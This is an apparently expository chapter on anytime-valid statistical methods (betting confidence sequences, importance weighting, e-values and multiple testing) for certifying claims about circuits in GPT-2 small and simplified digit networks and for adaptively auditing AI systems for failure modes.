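A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses beliefs about the success rate θ before the experiment, and updates it to a posterior as results arrive. The reason for stopping does not affect the posterior. With s successes and f failures, the probability of the observed sequence is proportional to θ^s × (1 − θ)^f. The decision to stop depended on the results and not on θ itself, so the stopping rule multiplies this expression by the same constant for every θ. The constant cancels in Bayes' theorem, so two researchers with the same prior and results reach the same posterior even if only one of them planned to stop there.

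The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported this argument with simulations in 2014. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes and extends them. Rouder generated 20,000 experiments under each of two hypotheses and stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 10 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about ten times as often as the other, so the stated odds remained accurate.

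Frequentists reply that this accuracy is an average over the prior. Suppose a researcher starts with a uniform prior on the success rate and certifies once the posterior probability of a rate above 0.90 reaches 95%. Twenty-eight successes in a row are enough. If the true rate is exactly 0.90, such a run has a 5.2% chance, and each later look adds to the chance of a false certification. With no limit on the looks, a false certification is eventually certain. Sokolova and Sokolov found that in their trial, a posterior threshold of 97.5% gave an error rate of 13.5% instead of the intended 2.5%. To correct this, they had to raise the threshold to about 99.8%, which left 69% power, slightly less than betting had.

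If true success rates are distributed as the prior describes, at least 95% of the Bayesian's claims will be right under any stopping rule, whereas the frequentist limits the error for every possible true rate, including the worst. The worst case matters for circuit claims because a researcher who adds and drops heads until a circuit seems to clear 0.90 will tend to end up with circuits near 0.90, and a uniform prior doesn't describe those. De Heide and Grünwald accept that stopping is harmless for someone whose prior expresses real beliefs, but they object to the default priors that most researchers use for convenience. Ramdas and colleagues add that the problem is especially severe when such a prior depends on the sample size.

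The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, each averaged over its prior. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) points out that it doesn't depend on the stopping rule. When the null hypothesis is a single value, such as θ = 0.90, the Bayes factor against it is also a test martingale. A researcher who waits for a Bayes factor of 20 before rejecting the null therefore has a frequentist error rate of at most 5%. If the prior odds were even, the posterior probability that the null is false is about 95%.

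### How many runs a claim needs

He and colleagues prove a lower limit on the cost of certifying a claim about a model's internals. It depends on how much one run reveals, on average, about the difference between the truth and the nearest case in which the claim is false. For a success rate p and a threshold τ, the nearest false case is a rate of exactly τ, and the information per run is

D = p × log(p/τ) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − τ)).

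Any rule that is sure to certify the true claim eventually, and certifies a false one with probability at most α, needs at least log(1/α)/D runs on average. To prove this in the simple case, let L be the probability of all the results under p divided by their probability under τ.

1. If p is the true rate, each run adds D to log L on average. When the researcher stops, the average of log L is D times the average number of runs.
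2. The chance of certifying if the rate were τ equals the average of 1/L under the true rate.
3. The average of 1/L is at least exp(−average of log L), because the exponential function curves upwards.
4. So α is at least exp(−D × average number of runs), which rearranges to the lower limit.

A gambler who knows p can nearly achieve this. If the true rate is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.90, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 0.95/0.90 = 1.056 after a success and by 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 after a failure. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by D = 0.0167 per run on average and has to reach log 20, or about 3.0.

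| True success rate | Least average number of runs to certify 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 42 |
| 0.97 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 179 |
| 0.93 | 542 |
| 0.92 | 1,265 |
| 0.91 | about 5,230 |

Near the threshold, D is roughly (p − τ)² / (2τ(1 − τ)), so the number of runs needed follows an inverse-square law, and halving the distance to the threshold requires about four times as many. Lowering α has a much smaller effect, since going from 0.05 to 0.01 adds only 54% to the number of runs.

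The formula applies to results scored as success or failure. Graded scores with the same mean are never harder to certify for a gambler who knows their distribution, and are usually easier, so the formula is a cautious guide for recovery. Real certifications run longer than the lower limit because nobody knows the true rate in advance. In the circuit audits by He and colleagues, the typical length was 3.5 to 19 times the limit, though these audits also had to find a good circuit among several candidates.

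### From pilot to verdict

For a single claim, the whole procedure is short:

1. Define the score and the target distribution, and choose α.
2. Run a pilot of perhaps 100 interventions to estimate the mean.
3. Choose the threshold, calculate the likely cost and set a budget. Record these, along with the betting rule, before the first run that counts.
4. Draw an input and an intervention from the target distribution, compute the score and update the wealth against the threshold. Repeat.
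5. Stop and certify when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the budget runs out first, report "not certified".

If the pilot influenced the threshold or the choice of heads, its scores can't count towards the certification. The pilot also gives only a rough idea of how many runs the certification will need. An estimate of 0.95 from 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.02, so the true rate could plausibly be 0.97 or 0.93. The lower limit is 82 runs at 0.97 but 542 at 0.93, and a sensible budget is several times the larger figure.

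Step 4 needs only one gambler. If the gambler only bets that the mean is above 0.90, they can't expect to gain when the true mean is 0.90 or lower, so a wealth of 20 is enough to reject the whole null hypothesis. Asiaee instead tracks the full interval and certifies when its lower limit reaches the threshold. This takes more computation but also gives an estimate to report.

A constant bet taken from the pilot is risky. The best bet for a true rate of 0.95 is 0.56. If the true rate is 0.92, a gambler using that bet tends to lose money, because losses from failures outweigh gains from successes, and will probably never certify the claim. In the clinical trial of Sokolova and Sokolov, power was 72% with the best constant bet, 12% with a bet a third as large and 59% with one about 1.6 times as large. Rules that adjust the bet as scores arrive, or mixtures of several bets, protect against a misleading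 pilot.

"Not certified" means only that the evidence didn't reach the required level within the budget. The claim may be false, it may be true by a margin too small to certify within the budget, or the bets may have been poor. Since the guarantee holds however long the experiment runs, a researcher who later gets more compute can resume from the current wealth, even if the decision to continue depends on how close the first attempt came.

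Giving up early is always allowed, because an experiment that ends without a claim can't produce a false one. To show that the mean is below 0.90, the researcher needs a second gambler who bets downward. Sokolova and Sokolov compared two ways of showing that an effect is below a threshold, using simulated trials of a treatment with a very small benefit. A separate test for the absence of a worthwhile benefit succeeded in 54% of trials, while the upper limit of a 95% confidence sequence ruled it out in only 14%. Part of the difference must come from the separate test's higher error level, which was 10%.

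With one threshold fixed in advance, each gambler can use the full α. If the true mean is at least 0.90, only the claim that it is lower can be false, and vice versa, so the chance of a false claim is still at most 5%. An experimenter who chooses which limit of an interval to report after seeing the results must still divide α between the two limits.

### Certifying simplified digit networks

Asiaee applied this procedure to the simplified versions of the handwritten-digit network under mild swaps, where each retained unit had a 0.1 chance of being swapped. Each claim was that a version's fidelity is at least 0.90. One version kept units at random as a baseline. The table compares the number of samples each claim took with the lower limit on that number, calculated from the estimated fidelity.

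| Simplified network | Fidelity | Lower limit | Betting | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most variable units | 0.990 | 42 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merged into 256 | 0.984 | 51 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Merged into 128 | 0.956 | 139 | 131 | 3,393 |
| 256 random units | 0.954 | 151 | 249 | 3,549 |
| Merged into 64 | 0.929 | 582 | 1,813 | over 10,000 |
| 128 most variable units | 0.917 | 1,768 | 4,725 | over 10,000 |

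Betting needed between 0.9 and 3.1 times as many samples as the lower limit. One result is below the limit, which can happen by chance because the limit applies to the average over many experiments. Chance has a large effect near the threshold. In five further runs on the network in the last row, the median was only 1,217 samples.

Hoeffding's bound with divided error took 13 to 26 times as many samples as betting wherever both succeeded. For the stricter claim of 0.95, betting needed 252 samples for the 256 most variable units and 342 for the merged version, compared with 6,888 and 9,849 for Hoeffding's bound.

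Other claims failed outright. Keeping only the 64 most variable units gave a fidelity of 0.633, so no amount of data would certify 0.90. Under severe swaps, the upper limit of the interval for the best simplified network was only about 0.735 after 5,000 samples. This rules out 0.90, which is a much stronger result than "not certified".

A fourth method, which Asiaee calls hard pruning, removed units by setting them to zero. Even when it kept 384 of the 512 units, its fidelity was about 0.10, which is what guessing among ten digits would achieve. Losing that many units can't explain the low fidelity, since a random choice of 384 units had a fidelity of 0.988. A confidence bound can't identify the cause, because it would certify that the fidelity is low whether the method itself or a mistake in the code was responsible.

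### Certifying circuits in GPT-2 small

Asiaee measured clipped recovery on the indirect-object task for five circuits in GPT-2 small, with a budget of 2,000 samples per circuit. The smallest circuit is the three name-copying heads.

| Heads in the circuit | Mean recovery | Samples to certify 0.90, betting | Samples to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Samples to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
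| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

Hoeffding's bound could not certify any of the circuits at 0.95 within the budget. With the betting bound, certifying at 0.95 took many more samples when the margin was smaller. The 7-head circuit, which is 0.009 above the threshold, needed more than four times as many samples as the 13-head circuit, which is 0.022 above it.

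The numbers of scores needed to certify 0.90 are nearly identical because the bets are capped. At the maximum bet of 0.5, a score of 0.972 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.036, so the gambler needs 85 such scores to reach a wealth of 20, even if the scores never vary.

Going from 3 heads to 13 raises the estimated recovery by less than one percentage point. Asiaee reads this as diminishing returns once the name-copying heads are in the circuit. All five circuits easily pass certification at 0.90, so passing doesn't show which one is better.

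### Checking the coverage under constant peeking

The theorem guarantees coverage only if the code implements it correctly, so Asiaee also tested coverage by simulation. He used one simplified digit network throughout, estimated its true disagreement rate from 100,000 samples, and ran 500 experiments of up to 2,000 samples each. Under the harshest protocol, he checked the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen in advance.

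| Stated coverage | Betting, with peeking | Hoeffding, with peeking |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 90% | 93.0% | 100% |

At the 95% level, the betting interval missed the true value in 17 of the 500 experiments, fewer than the average of 25 that the guarantee allows. If the chosen value was the true one, Pocock's error rates imply that an ordinary 95% interval would have missed far more often over 200 looks. Hoeffding's intervals never missed, which suggests they were wider than the guarantee required.

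The check covers only one network and one true value. It could reveal a serious programming error, but the guarantee for other networks comes from the proof.

### Comparing two explanations on the same draws

A researcher often wants to know which of two explanations is better, rather than whether either passes a threshold. Testing both on the same inputs and interventions requires far fewer draws. For each draw, the researcher records the difference D between the two scores (unrelated to the information D above). D lies between −1 and 1, so (D + 1)/2 lies between 0 and 1, and any of the earlier confidence sequences applies. If the two explanations have equal mean scores, the mean of (D + 1)/2 is 0.5, so the researcher can stop once the interval excludes 0.5.

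Pairing helps because both explanations tend to fail on the same difficult draws. In an invented example with 1,000 draws, two simplified networks both disagree with the original on 385 draws, only the first disagrees on 60, and only the second disagrees on 93. The average difference in disagreement is (60 − 93)/1,000 = −0.033. The 385 shared failures cancel, as do the draws on which both networks succeed, so only the other 153 draws add noise. If each network had its own independent draws, the variance of the difference would be more than three times as large, and the researcher would need about three times as many draws per network for the same precision.

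Asiaee's example compares merging units with keeping random ones, at 256 units and under severe swaps. The estimated difference in disagreement was −0.033, in favour of merging. Hoeffding's interval runs from −0.100 to 0.034 (half-width 0.067), so it leaves open which method is better. The betting interval runs from −0.049 to −0.017 (half-width 0.016) and excludes zero, so merging is better than a random choice of units under these swaps, but by no more than about five percentage points. Hoeffding's interval doesn't narrow when noise cancels in the differences, because its width depends only on their range, which is twice the range of a single score.

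## Choosing interventions as the results come in

When some interventions start to fail, a researcher usually wants to run more of the same kind. This changes the mix of interventions, so a plain average of the scores no longer estimates the mean under the target distribution. If the researcher draws each intervention at random with known probabilities, weights based on those probabilities can correct the average, and the confidence sequences described earlier still apply. If a person or an AI agent picks the next target without known probabilities, nobody can calculate the weights, and the data support a different kind of claim.

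### Weights that restore the target distribution

Let Π(i) be the probability of intervention i under the target distribution, and q(i) its probability under the sampler, the distribution from which the researcher draws the next intervention. The sampler may change before every run and may depend on the whole history, but not on the score that the next run will produce. Statisticians call such a choice predictable, and the bets in a betting confidence sequence have to be predictable too. A researcher breaks this rule by running two interventions and recording only the one that failed, or by discarding a run as a warm-up after seeing its score.

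The correction is to multiply each score Y by its importance weight, w = Π(i)/q(i). The weighted score wY has the right mean whatever the history:

1. Given the history, the sampler draws intervention i with probability q(i). Call the average score of that intervention over inputs s(i).
2. Its contribution to the mean of wY is q(i) × Π(i)/q(i) × s(i), which equals Π(i) × s(i).
3. Adding up these contributions over all interventions gives θ, the mean under the target distribution.

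The average of the weighted scores is therefore an unbiased estimate of θ at any sample size fixed in advance. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this kind of estimator in 1952. A betting confidence sequence requires only that bets against the true mean be fair, and bets on the weighted scores meet that requirement.

The cancellation in step 2 fails if the sampler never draws an intervention that the target distribution includes, and it is useless in practice if q(i) is tiny compared with Π(i). Suppose a researcher has swapped each of 256 units with probability 0.1 and wants to reuse the data for a claim about swaps with probability 0.5. A typical draw swaps 26 units, and its weight is about 3 × 10^−41. Nearly all the weight belongs to draws that swap about half the units, which the sampler will almost never produce.

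Asiaee prevents large weights by mixing the target distribution with an auxiliary sampler q̃, which can concentrate on likely failures:

q = (1 − a)Π + a·q̃.

For each run, the researcher in effect draws from q̃ with probability a and from Π otherwise. Since q(i) is at least (1 − a)Π(i), no weight exceeds 1/(1 − a). This limit is about 1.43 when a is 0.3 and 2 when a is 0.5.

### A worked example

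Suppose 90% of the interventions in the target distribution are easy and fail 1% of the time, and the other 10% are hard and fail 40% of the time. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049. The researcher sets a to 0.5 and has the auxiliary sampler always draw a hard intervention.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target distribution | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Share of the runs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
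| Failure rate | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Weight | 2 | 0.18 |

The unweighted failure rate tends to 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.2245, more than four times the true rate of 0.049. The weighted rate tends to 0.45 × 2 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.40 ≈ 0.049, which matches the true rate.

The weighted scores also vary less. A weighted score from the mixture has a variance of 0.023, compared with 0.049 × 0.951 = 0.047 for a single draw from the target distribution. The variance is lower because most failures come from hard interventions, which get five and a half times as many runs under the mixture. But sampling hard interventions too often raises the variance. When a is 0.9, easy interventions have a weight of 10, and the rare failures among them raise the variance to 0.092, about twice that of ordinary sampling.

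The choice between weighting failures and weighting successes also affects the variance. Both give unbiased estimates, but the weighted successes in this example have a variance of 0.89, almost 40 times that of the weighted failures. About 78% of the runs succeed, and each success counts as 2 if the intervention was easy but only 0.18 if it was hard, so the scores vary a great deal even among successes. For a score that is usually close to 1, such as recovery in a good circuit, the researcher should weight the shortfall, 1 − Y.

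### When a smaller variance saves runs

Hoeffding's bound widens under the mixture, even though the variance has halved, because the weighted scores range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. At 2,000 runs, the half-width of the version with divided error doubles from 0.070 to 0.139, and the researcher would need more than four times as many runs to get it back to 0.070.

A gambler's wealth depends on the weighted scores that actually occur. In the example, a score of 2 occurs in fewer than one run in 200, so it has little effect on a modest bet. The range of possible scores still limits the size of the bet, because the gambler's wealth must not fall below zero even after the worst score. If the gambler bets that the failure rate is above m, the worst score is 0, and the largest allowed bet is 1/m, the same as without weights. If the gambler bets that the rate is below m, the worst score is 2,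 and the largest allowed bet falls from 1/(1 − m) without weights to 1/(2 − m).

This makes adaptive sampling much more useful for one kind of claim than for the other. The table shows how many runs a gambler making the best constant bet would typically need to multiply the stake by 20.

| Claim | Drawing from the target distribution | Mixture with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate is above 0.03 | 573 | 163 |
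| Failure rate is below 0.10 | 172 | 174 |

The mixture cuts the number of runs needed to show that the failure rate is above 0.03 by more than two thirds, but it barely changes the number needed to show that the rate is below 0.10. The low variance favors a large bet on the second claim, but the largest allowed bet is 0.53, and at that size the gambler would lose everything if an easy intervention failed once.

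### Asiaee's comparison of samplers

Asiaee tested adaptive sampling on the simplified digit networks by comparing three samplers, all with betting bounds. The first drew from the target distribution. The other two were mixtures with a = 0.3. One mixture had a fixed auxiliary sampler that favoured units with strong connections to the next layer. The other updated its auxiliary sampler after every 100 samples to favour units that had often been involved in disagreements.

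The exclusion task was to show that the network with units merged into 256 had a fidelity below 0.70 under severe swaps, where its fidelity was about 0.55. The certification task was to show that the network that kept the 128 most variable units had a fidelity of at least 0.90 under mild swaps, where its fidelity was about 0.92. Each sampler ran five times per task, with matching random seeds. The table gives the median number of samples, with the interquartile range in brackets.

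| Sampler | Exclude a fidelity of 0.70 | Certify a fidelity of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 88 (86–150) | 1,217 (763–3,263) |
| Updated from past failures | 118 (101–129) | 3,800 (806–4,031) |
| Fixed preference | 201 (151–219) | 1,708 (1,501–3,007) |

Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling helps find failures but hurts certification, though five seeds give only limited support for this. In the exclusion task, the updated sampler was faster than the fixed one on all five seeds, which would happen about 3% of the time if the two were equally likely to win on each seed. It beat ordinary sampling on three of the five seeds, which is as close to a tie as five seeds allow. In the certification task, the ranges overlap so much that another five seeds could easily reverse the order.

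The exclusion task also hardly tested learning from failures. The updated sampler treats all units alike until its first update, at 100 samples, and the middle half of its runs ended between 101 and 129 samples. It therefore probably beat the fixed sampler because strong connections poorly predicted where the networks disagree.

The betting rule also put both mixtures at a disadvantage. Asiaee divides each weighted score by the largest possible weight, so that it falls between 0 and 1 again, and then caps the bets at 1/2 as usual. On the original scale, the cap is 0.35 when a is 0.3. Without weights, the best bet in the exclusion task would be about 0.7, so this lower cap slows the gambler down. The weights don't require a lower cap there, because the bet is that the failure rate is high.

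A second experiment shows the effect of the cap more clearly. Asiaee varied *a* for the network that kept the 256 most variable units, which has a fidelity of 0.990 under mild swaps. All runs used the fixed auxiliary sampler, with three seeds for each value of *a*. The last column of the table gives the calculated number of samples the capped gambler would need to certify a fidelity of 0.90 if the two networks never disagreed.

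| a | Median to certify 0.95 | Median to certify 0.90 | Needed for 0.90 with no disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 64 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 96 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 199 | 101 | 77 |
| 0.3 | 240 | 121 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 328 | 156 | 122 |
| 0.7 | 575 | 255 | 202 |

The small dip in the second column is within the noise of three seeds, but the slowdown at higher values of a is systematic. The last column rises by almost as much as the medians for 0.90, so smaller bets account for most of the slowdown. A bolder betting rule would reduce the number of samples but could not eliminate the slowdown. With a at 0.7, even the largest bet that can't bankrupt the gambler would need 99 agreements in a row to certify 0.90, compared with 29 under ordinary sampling.

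The guarantee held in 500 simulated experiments with a = 0.3. The 95% betting interval contained the true disagreement rate every time, and the 90% interval contained it 99.6% of the time. Adaptive sampling may therefore reduce efficiency, but it doesn't make the interval invalid. Drawing from the target distribution is the sensible default for certifying a circuit that already looks good.

### Earlier work on recommendation systems and trials

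These methods come from research on contextual bandits, systems that repeatedly observe a situation, choose an action and receive a reward. For example, a website might choose which article to show each visitor. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under the website's old selection rule to estimate how a new rule would have performed. The weight is the new rule's probability of the chosen action divided by the old rule's. In an interpretability experiment, the target distribution corresponds to the new rule and the sampler to the old one.

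Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, appear to have built the first confidence sequences for this problem. Their gambler places two bets on each run. With reward r and candidate mean v, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − v).

The bet on w − 1 can cancel noise that comes from the weights alone, even though its expected profit is zero because the weights always average 1. In the worked example, weighted successes had a variance of 0.89. Subtracting w − 1 from a weighted success w(1 − Y) leaves 1 − wY, which has the same mean and a variance of only 0.023. A gambler with both bets can therefore recover from weighting 1 − Y when weighting Y would have given less variance. In simulations by Karampatziakis and colleagues, the version with both bets also had coverage closer to the stated 95%, while the version without the bet on w − 1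 gave wider intervals than necessary.

One test of the method used a system that classifies handwritten digits. A new rule was better than the current one by about 0.17 in average reward. Data collected entirely under the current rule established that the new rule was better, at an error level of 0.01, after 657 samples. A direct comparison, with half the samples under each rule, took 440. Using the weights required about 50% more data, but the owners of a real system would not have had to expose anyone to an untested rule. Interpretability researchers can intervene on a model freely, so they rarely have this reason to collect the extra data.

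The original guarantee assumed that the sampler stays the same. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to samplers that change in response to past data. The sampler may also use the current input, as long as the weight compares the two probabilities for that same input. An interpretability experiment can therefore use gradients computed on a sentence to help choose which components to patch when the model runs on that sentence.

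Their method also works when the largest possible weight is unknown. They describe a trial that gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5 but gives it to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights for treated patients are 5, but the largest is 1,000, so a bound that scales with the largest weight would be far too wide. They therefore bet only that a weighted score is higher than the candidate value. The worst result for that bet is a weighted score of 0, however large the weights are. To get an upper limit on the mean of Y, they use the same method to find a lower limit on the mean of 1 − Y, then subtract it from 1.

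Predicting the score can reduce the noise further. The researcher replaces wY with the average prediction under the target distribution plus w times the prediction error on the current run. The mean stays the same even if the predictions are bad. If every recovery score is close to 0.96 and the researcher predicts 0.96, the weights multiply only small errors instead of the whole score. Waudby-Smith and colleagues found that this made the bounds narrower in long experiments but wider early on, because the adjusted scores can be negative and the gambler has to bet more cautiously.

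### Prompts need weights too

Asiaee's theorem covers adaptively chosen interventions, but it assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the stated input distribution. Researchers often choose the input sentences adaptively too, and then the weight has to include the sentence's probability.

In the earlier example with 15 sentence templates, setting aside a tenth of the runs for the fifteenth lowered the expected success rate from 0.92 to 0.878. This is a mixture with a = 0.1. The fifteenth template makes up 1/15 of the target distribution and 0.16 of the runs, so its sentences have a weight of 0.42. The other sentences have a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11. The weighted success rate is 0.84 × 1.11 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.92.

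Two papers from 2026 apply the same idea to benchmark questions for language models. *CELEUS* (2026) chooses questions from a fixed pool without repeats, favouring those whose scores are hard to predict. Its estimate combines the real scores of questions already tested, predicted scores for the rest, and a weighted correction for the prediction error on the newest question. It needed 54% to 62% fewer tested questions than existing methods to reach a chosen precision. This is a better result for adaptive sampling than Asiaee's, but it compares whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling. The method was also designed to produce a narrow interval, not a one-sided certification. Some of the reduction came from small language models' predictions, which improved efficiency by 10% to 23% over a version without them.

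Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model would get right, and compared several adaptive rules with uniform sampling. On some of their synthetic datasets, uniform sampling did better than the more elaborate rules.

Part of their explanation is again the limit on bets, which depends on the question least likely to be sampled. With N questions and a smallest sampling probability of h, a bet that the mean is above m can be at most 1/(m + 1/(Nh)). For m = 0.5, this limit is 0.67 under uniform sampling. If one question is ten times less likely to be sampled than that, the limit falls to 0.095, a seventh as large. A sampler that concentrates on a few informative questions can therefore lose more from smaller bets than it gains from better data.

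### When the next target is someone's choice

All these corrections need the sampler's probabilities. Waudby-Smith and colleagues contrast two popular search rules. Thompson sampling tries each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the evidence so far. Weights work with this rule if the researcher can compute those probabilities. An upper-confidence-bound rule always tries the option with the highest plausible score. Its choice is certain given the history, so every other option has probability 0 and no weights exist.

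A researcher who reads through the failures and decides what to try next is in the same position, as is an AI agent like the one Haklay and colleagues tested. The agent's choice may be random, but nobody knows how likely it was to propose each possible experiment.

Randomizing whether to follow the agent's choice can sometimes restore the weights. The agent announces its choice before the run, and the program follows it with probability a and otherwise draws from the target distribution. The auxiliary sampler gives probability 1 to the announced choice, so all the probabilities are known, however the agent made its choice. This works best if the agent names a group. If it names one template out of 15 and a is 0.5, sentences from that template have a weight of 0.125 and still inform the estimate. If it names a single sentence out of 103 million, that sentence's weight is practically zero,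 and the run is useful only for exploration.

### Betting that a weak spot exists

Without randomization, the runs can't support a claim about an average, but they can still show that a weak spot exists. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that lets an auditor search in any way and stop at any time. The paper defines a weak spot, or failure mode, as a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of the population, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score is below a threshold, such as 0.85.

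The test has two null hypotheses. The model's null is that there is no failure mode, so every sufficiently common group scores at least 0.85. Rejecting it establishes that the system has a failure mode. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode by run m, so every group it selects from then on scores below 0.85. Rejecting it means the system has passed the audit.

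To test the model's null, the auditor names a group, draws an input from it at random and bets that the system will do badly. The simplest bet compares two success rates. If the auditor bets on a rate of 0.60 against the threshold of 0.85, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. The expected factor is 1 if the group's true rate is 0.85 and below 1 if the rate is higher.

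The null hypothesis for the model is that every group the auditor is allowed to name has a rate of at least 0.85. If this is true, the auditor never has a favourable bet and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. Because the hypothesis covers each group separately, the auditor can sample the groups in any proportions without using weights. If the auditor finds a group with a true rate of 0.60, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 16 inputs.

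Zhou and colleagues also developed two refinements. One replaces the fixed guess of 0.60 with an estimate that the auditor updates from past results. The other allows for an auditor who needs time to find a weak spot. It divides the starting money among many accounts that open at different times, so losses during the search affect only the accounts already open.

### Why the auditor must not choose the individual input

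The guarantee holds only if questions are drawn at random from the chosen group. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, which puts the group above the threshold of 0.85. An auditor who can tell which ten questions are too hard for the system could ask only those. Each wrong answer multiplies the evidence against the model's null by 2.67, so after four of them the auditor would reject it and wrongly conclude that chemistry is a failure mode.

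The experiments in the paper did not fully follow this rule. In one of them, the auditor chose the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy and then removed it from the pool. This was harmless because the researchers had simulated the answers. Each question had its own random chance of a wrong answer, and in the simulation without a failure mode that chance was never above 15%. But in an interchange intervention, choosing the sentence, the donor and the components fixes the score, so an auditor who learns to predict the failures could break the guarantee.

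### Why nobody can pass early

The auditor can report a failure mode at any time but has to wait until run m to declare a pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better. Their proof compares two auditors who select the same groups up to run m − 1. From run m, the first moves to a failure mode and stays there, while the second never finds one. Their data have the same distribution before run m, so any test declares a pass by then equally often for both. A pass is an error for the first auditor, so a valid test can declare one at most 5% of the time. The same limit then applies to the second auditor, for whom a pass would be correct.

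From run m onwards, a second gambler bets that the selected groups score above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, even the largest possible bet increases the gambler's wealth by only 18% for each right answer, so the gambler needs 19 right answers in a row to reach a wealth of 20. If m is 40, the earliest possible pass is at run 58.

The two null hypotheses are never both true, because the auditor can't settle on a failure mode if none exists. Each test can therefore use the full 5% error level, as with two gamblers who bet in opposite directions on one threshold.

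However, both null hypotheses are false when a failure mode exists and the auditor misses it. The system then passes the audit even though the test has made no error. A pass establishes only that at least one group the auditor selected from run m onwards was at or above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the auditor's strategy were certain to end up on a failure mode whenever one exists, and m were large enough, a pass would mean the system has no failure mode. The proof concerns the limit as m grows, so it doesn't show how large m must be for a particular audit. A reported failure mode is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass.

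### Two audits of language models

The first experiment simulated right and wrong answers to 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Accuracy in biology and physics was always at least 85%. In chemistry it was 25% to 40% for a large flaw, 50% to 75% for a medium one, 60% to 77% for a small one, and 92% to 96% for a system with no flaw. The threshold was 0.85, m was 40, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. Zhou and colleagues repeated each simulation 100 times.

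The adaptive auditor was a set of small neural networks that learned from past answers to predict which questions the system would get wrong. It detected the flaws much more often than auditors with a fixed plan, such as sampling evenly from all subjects. Those auditors often passed a flawed system. The adaptive auditor did best with both refinements to the bets. An auditor who knew the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 questions, so much of the questioning in the other audits went to finding that group. When there was no flaw, none of the methods reported one, and the better auditors needed more questions before they declared a pass. The simulations gave similar results with m at 10 and 70.

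The second audit tested a real system that uses a language model to extract information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and was below the 83% threshold in 11 of them. Each category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, below the 5% minimum for a failure mode, but the two worst together make up 7% and have an average agreement of 63%.

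Over 40 repetitions, the version with both refinements again detected the problem more often than the other adaptive methods. The auditor did not know the categories, but it learned from the text to sample the weak ones more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. Because this system had failure modes, the experiment does not measure how often the test raises a false alarm on real data.

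Both experiments tested a system's outputs, not its internals. A circuit audit could use the same method, with the success of an interchange intervention as the score and sentence templates or donor types as the groups. Each of the 15 templates in the indirect-object task makes up 6.7% of the sentences, so one bad template would count as a failure mode. An agent could choose the template by any rule, as long as a random number generator chose the sentence.

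## Testing many components and searching for a circuit

A scan of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads produces a list of heads that seem to matter, but some may be listed by luck. Suppose the claim about each head is that patching it alone restores more than 5% of the behaviour on average. The null hypothesis for each head is that its mean recovery is at most 0.05, and a separate gambler bets against each null hypothesis. A wealth of 20 is enough evidence for one head chosen in advance. But if all 144 null hypotheses were true and the researcher reported every head whose gambler ever reached 20, the scan could produce about seven false claims on average.

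### Two ways to count errors

The family-wise error rate is the probability that the list contains any false claim. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims in the list, where an empty list counts as a share of zero. If every scan reported 20 heads and exactly one was wrong, the family-wise error rate would be 100% and the false discovery rate 5%. If no head has a real effect, every claim is false, so the two rates are equal.

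Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, consider the false discovery rate reasonable for picking out promising candidates for further study. A scan of heads usually has this purpose. The family-wise error rate is more suitable if the conclusion depends on every head in the list.

The false discovery rate is an average over many scans, so the share of false heads in a single list can be much higher. If every scan reported three heads, a rate of 10% would allow one of the three to be false in 30% of scans. The guarantee also covers only the list as a whole, so a researcher who picks the most surprising head and writes about it alone has no guarantee for that claim.

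### The Bonferroni rule

The Bonferroni rule limits the family-wise error rate by dividing α equally among the tests, so each of the 144 heads gets a confidence sequence with error level α/144. The chance that any of these sequences ever misses its true value is at most the sum of their error levels, which is α. In a one-sided betting test, each gambler's wealth then has to reach 144/α, which is 2,880 at α = 0.05.

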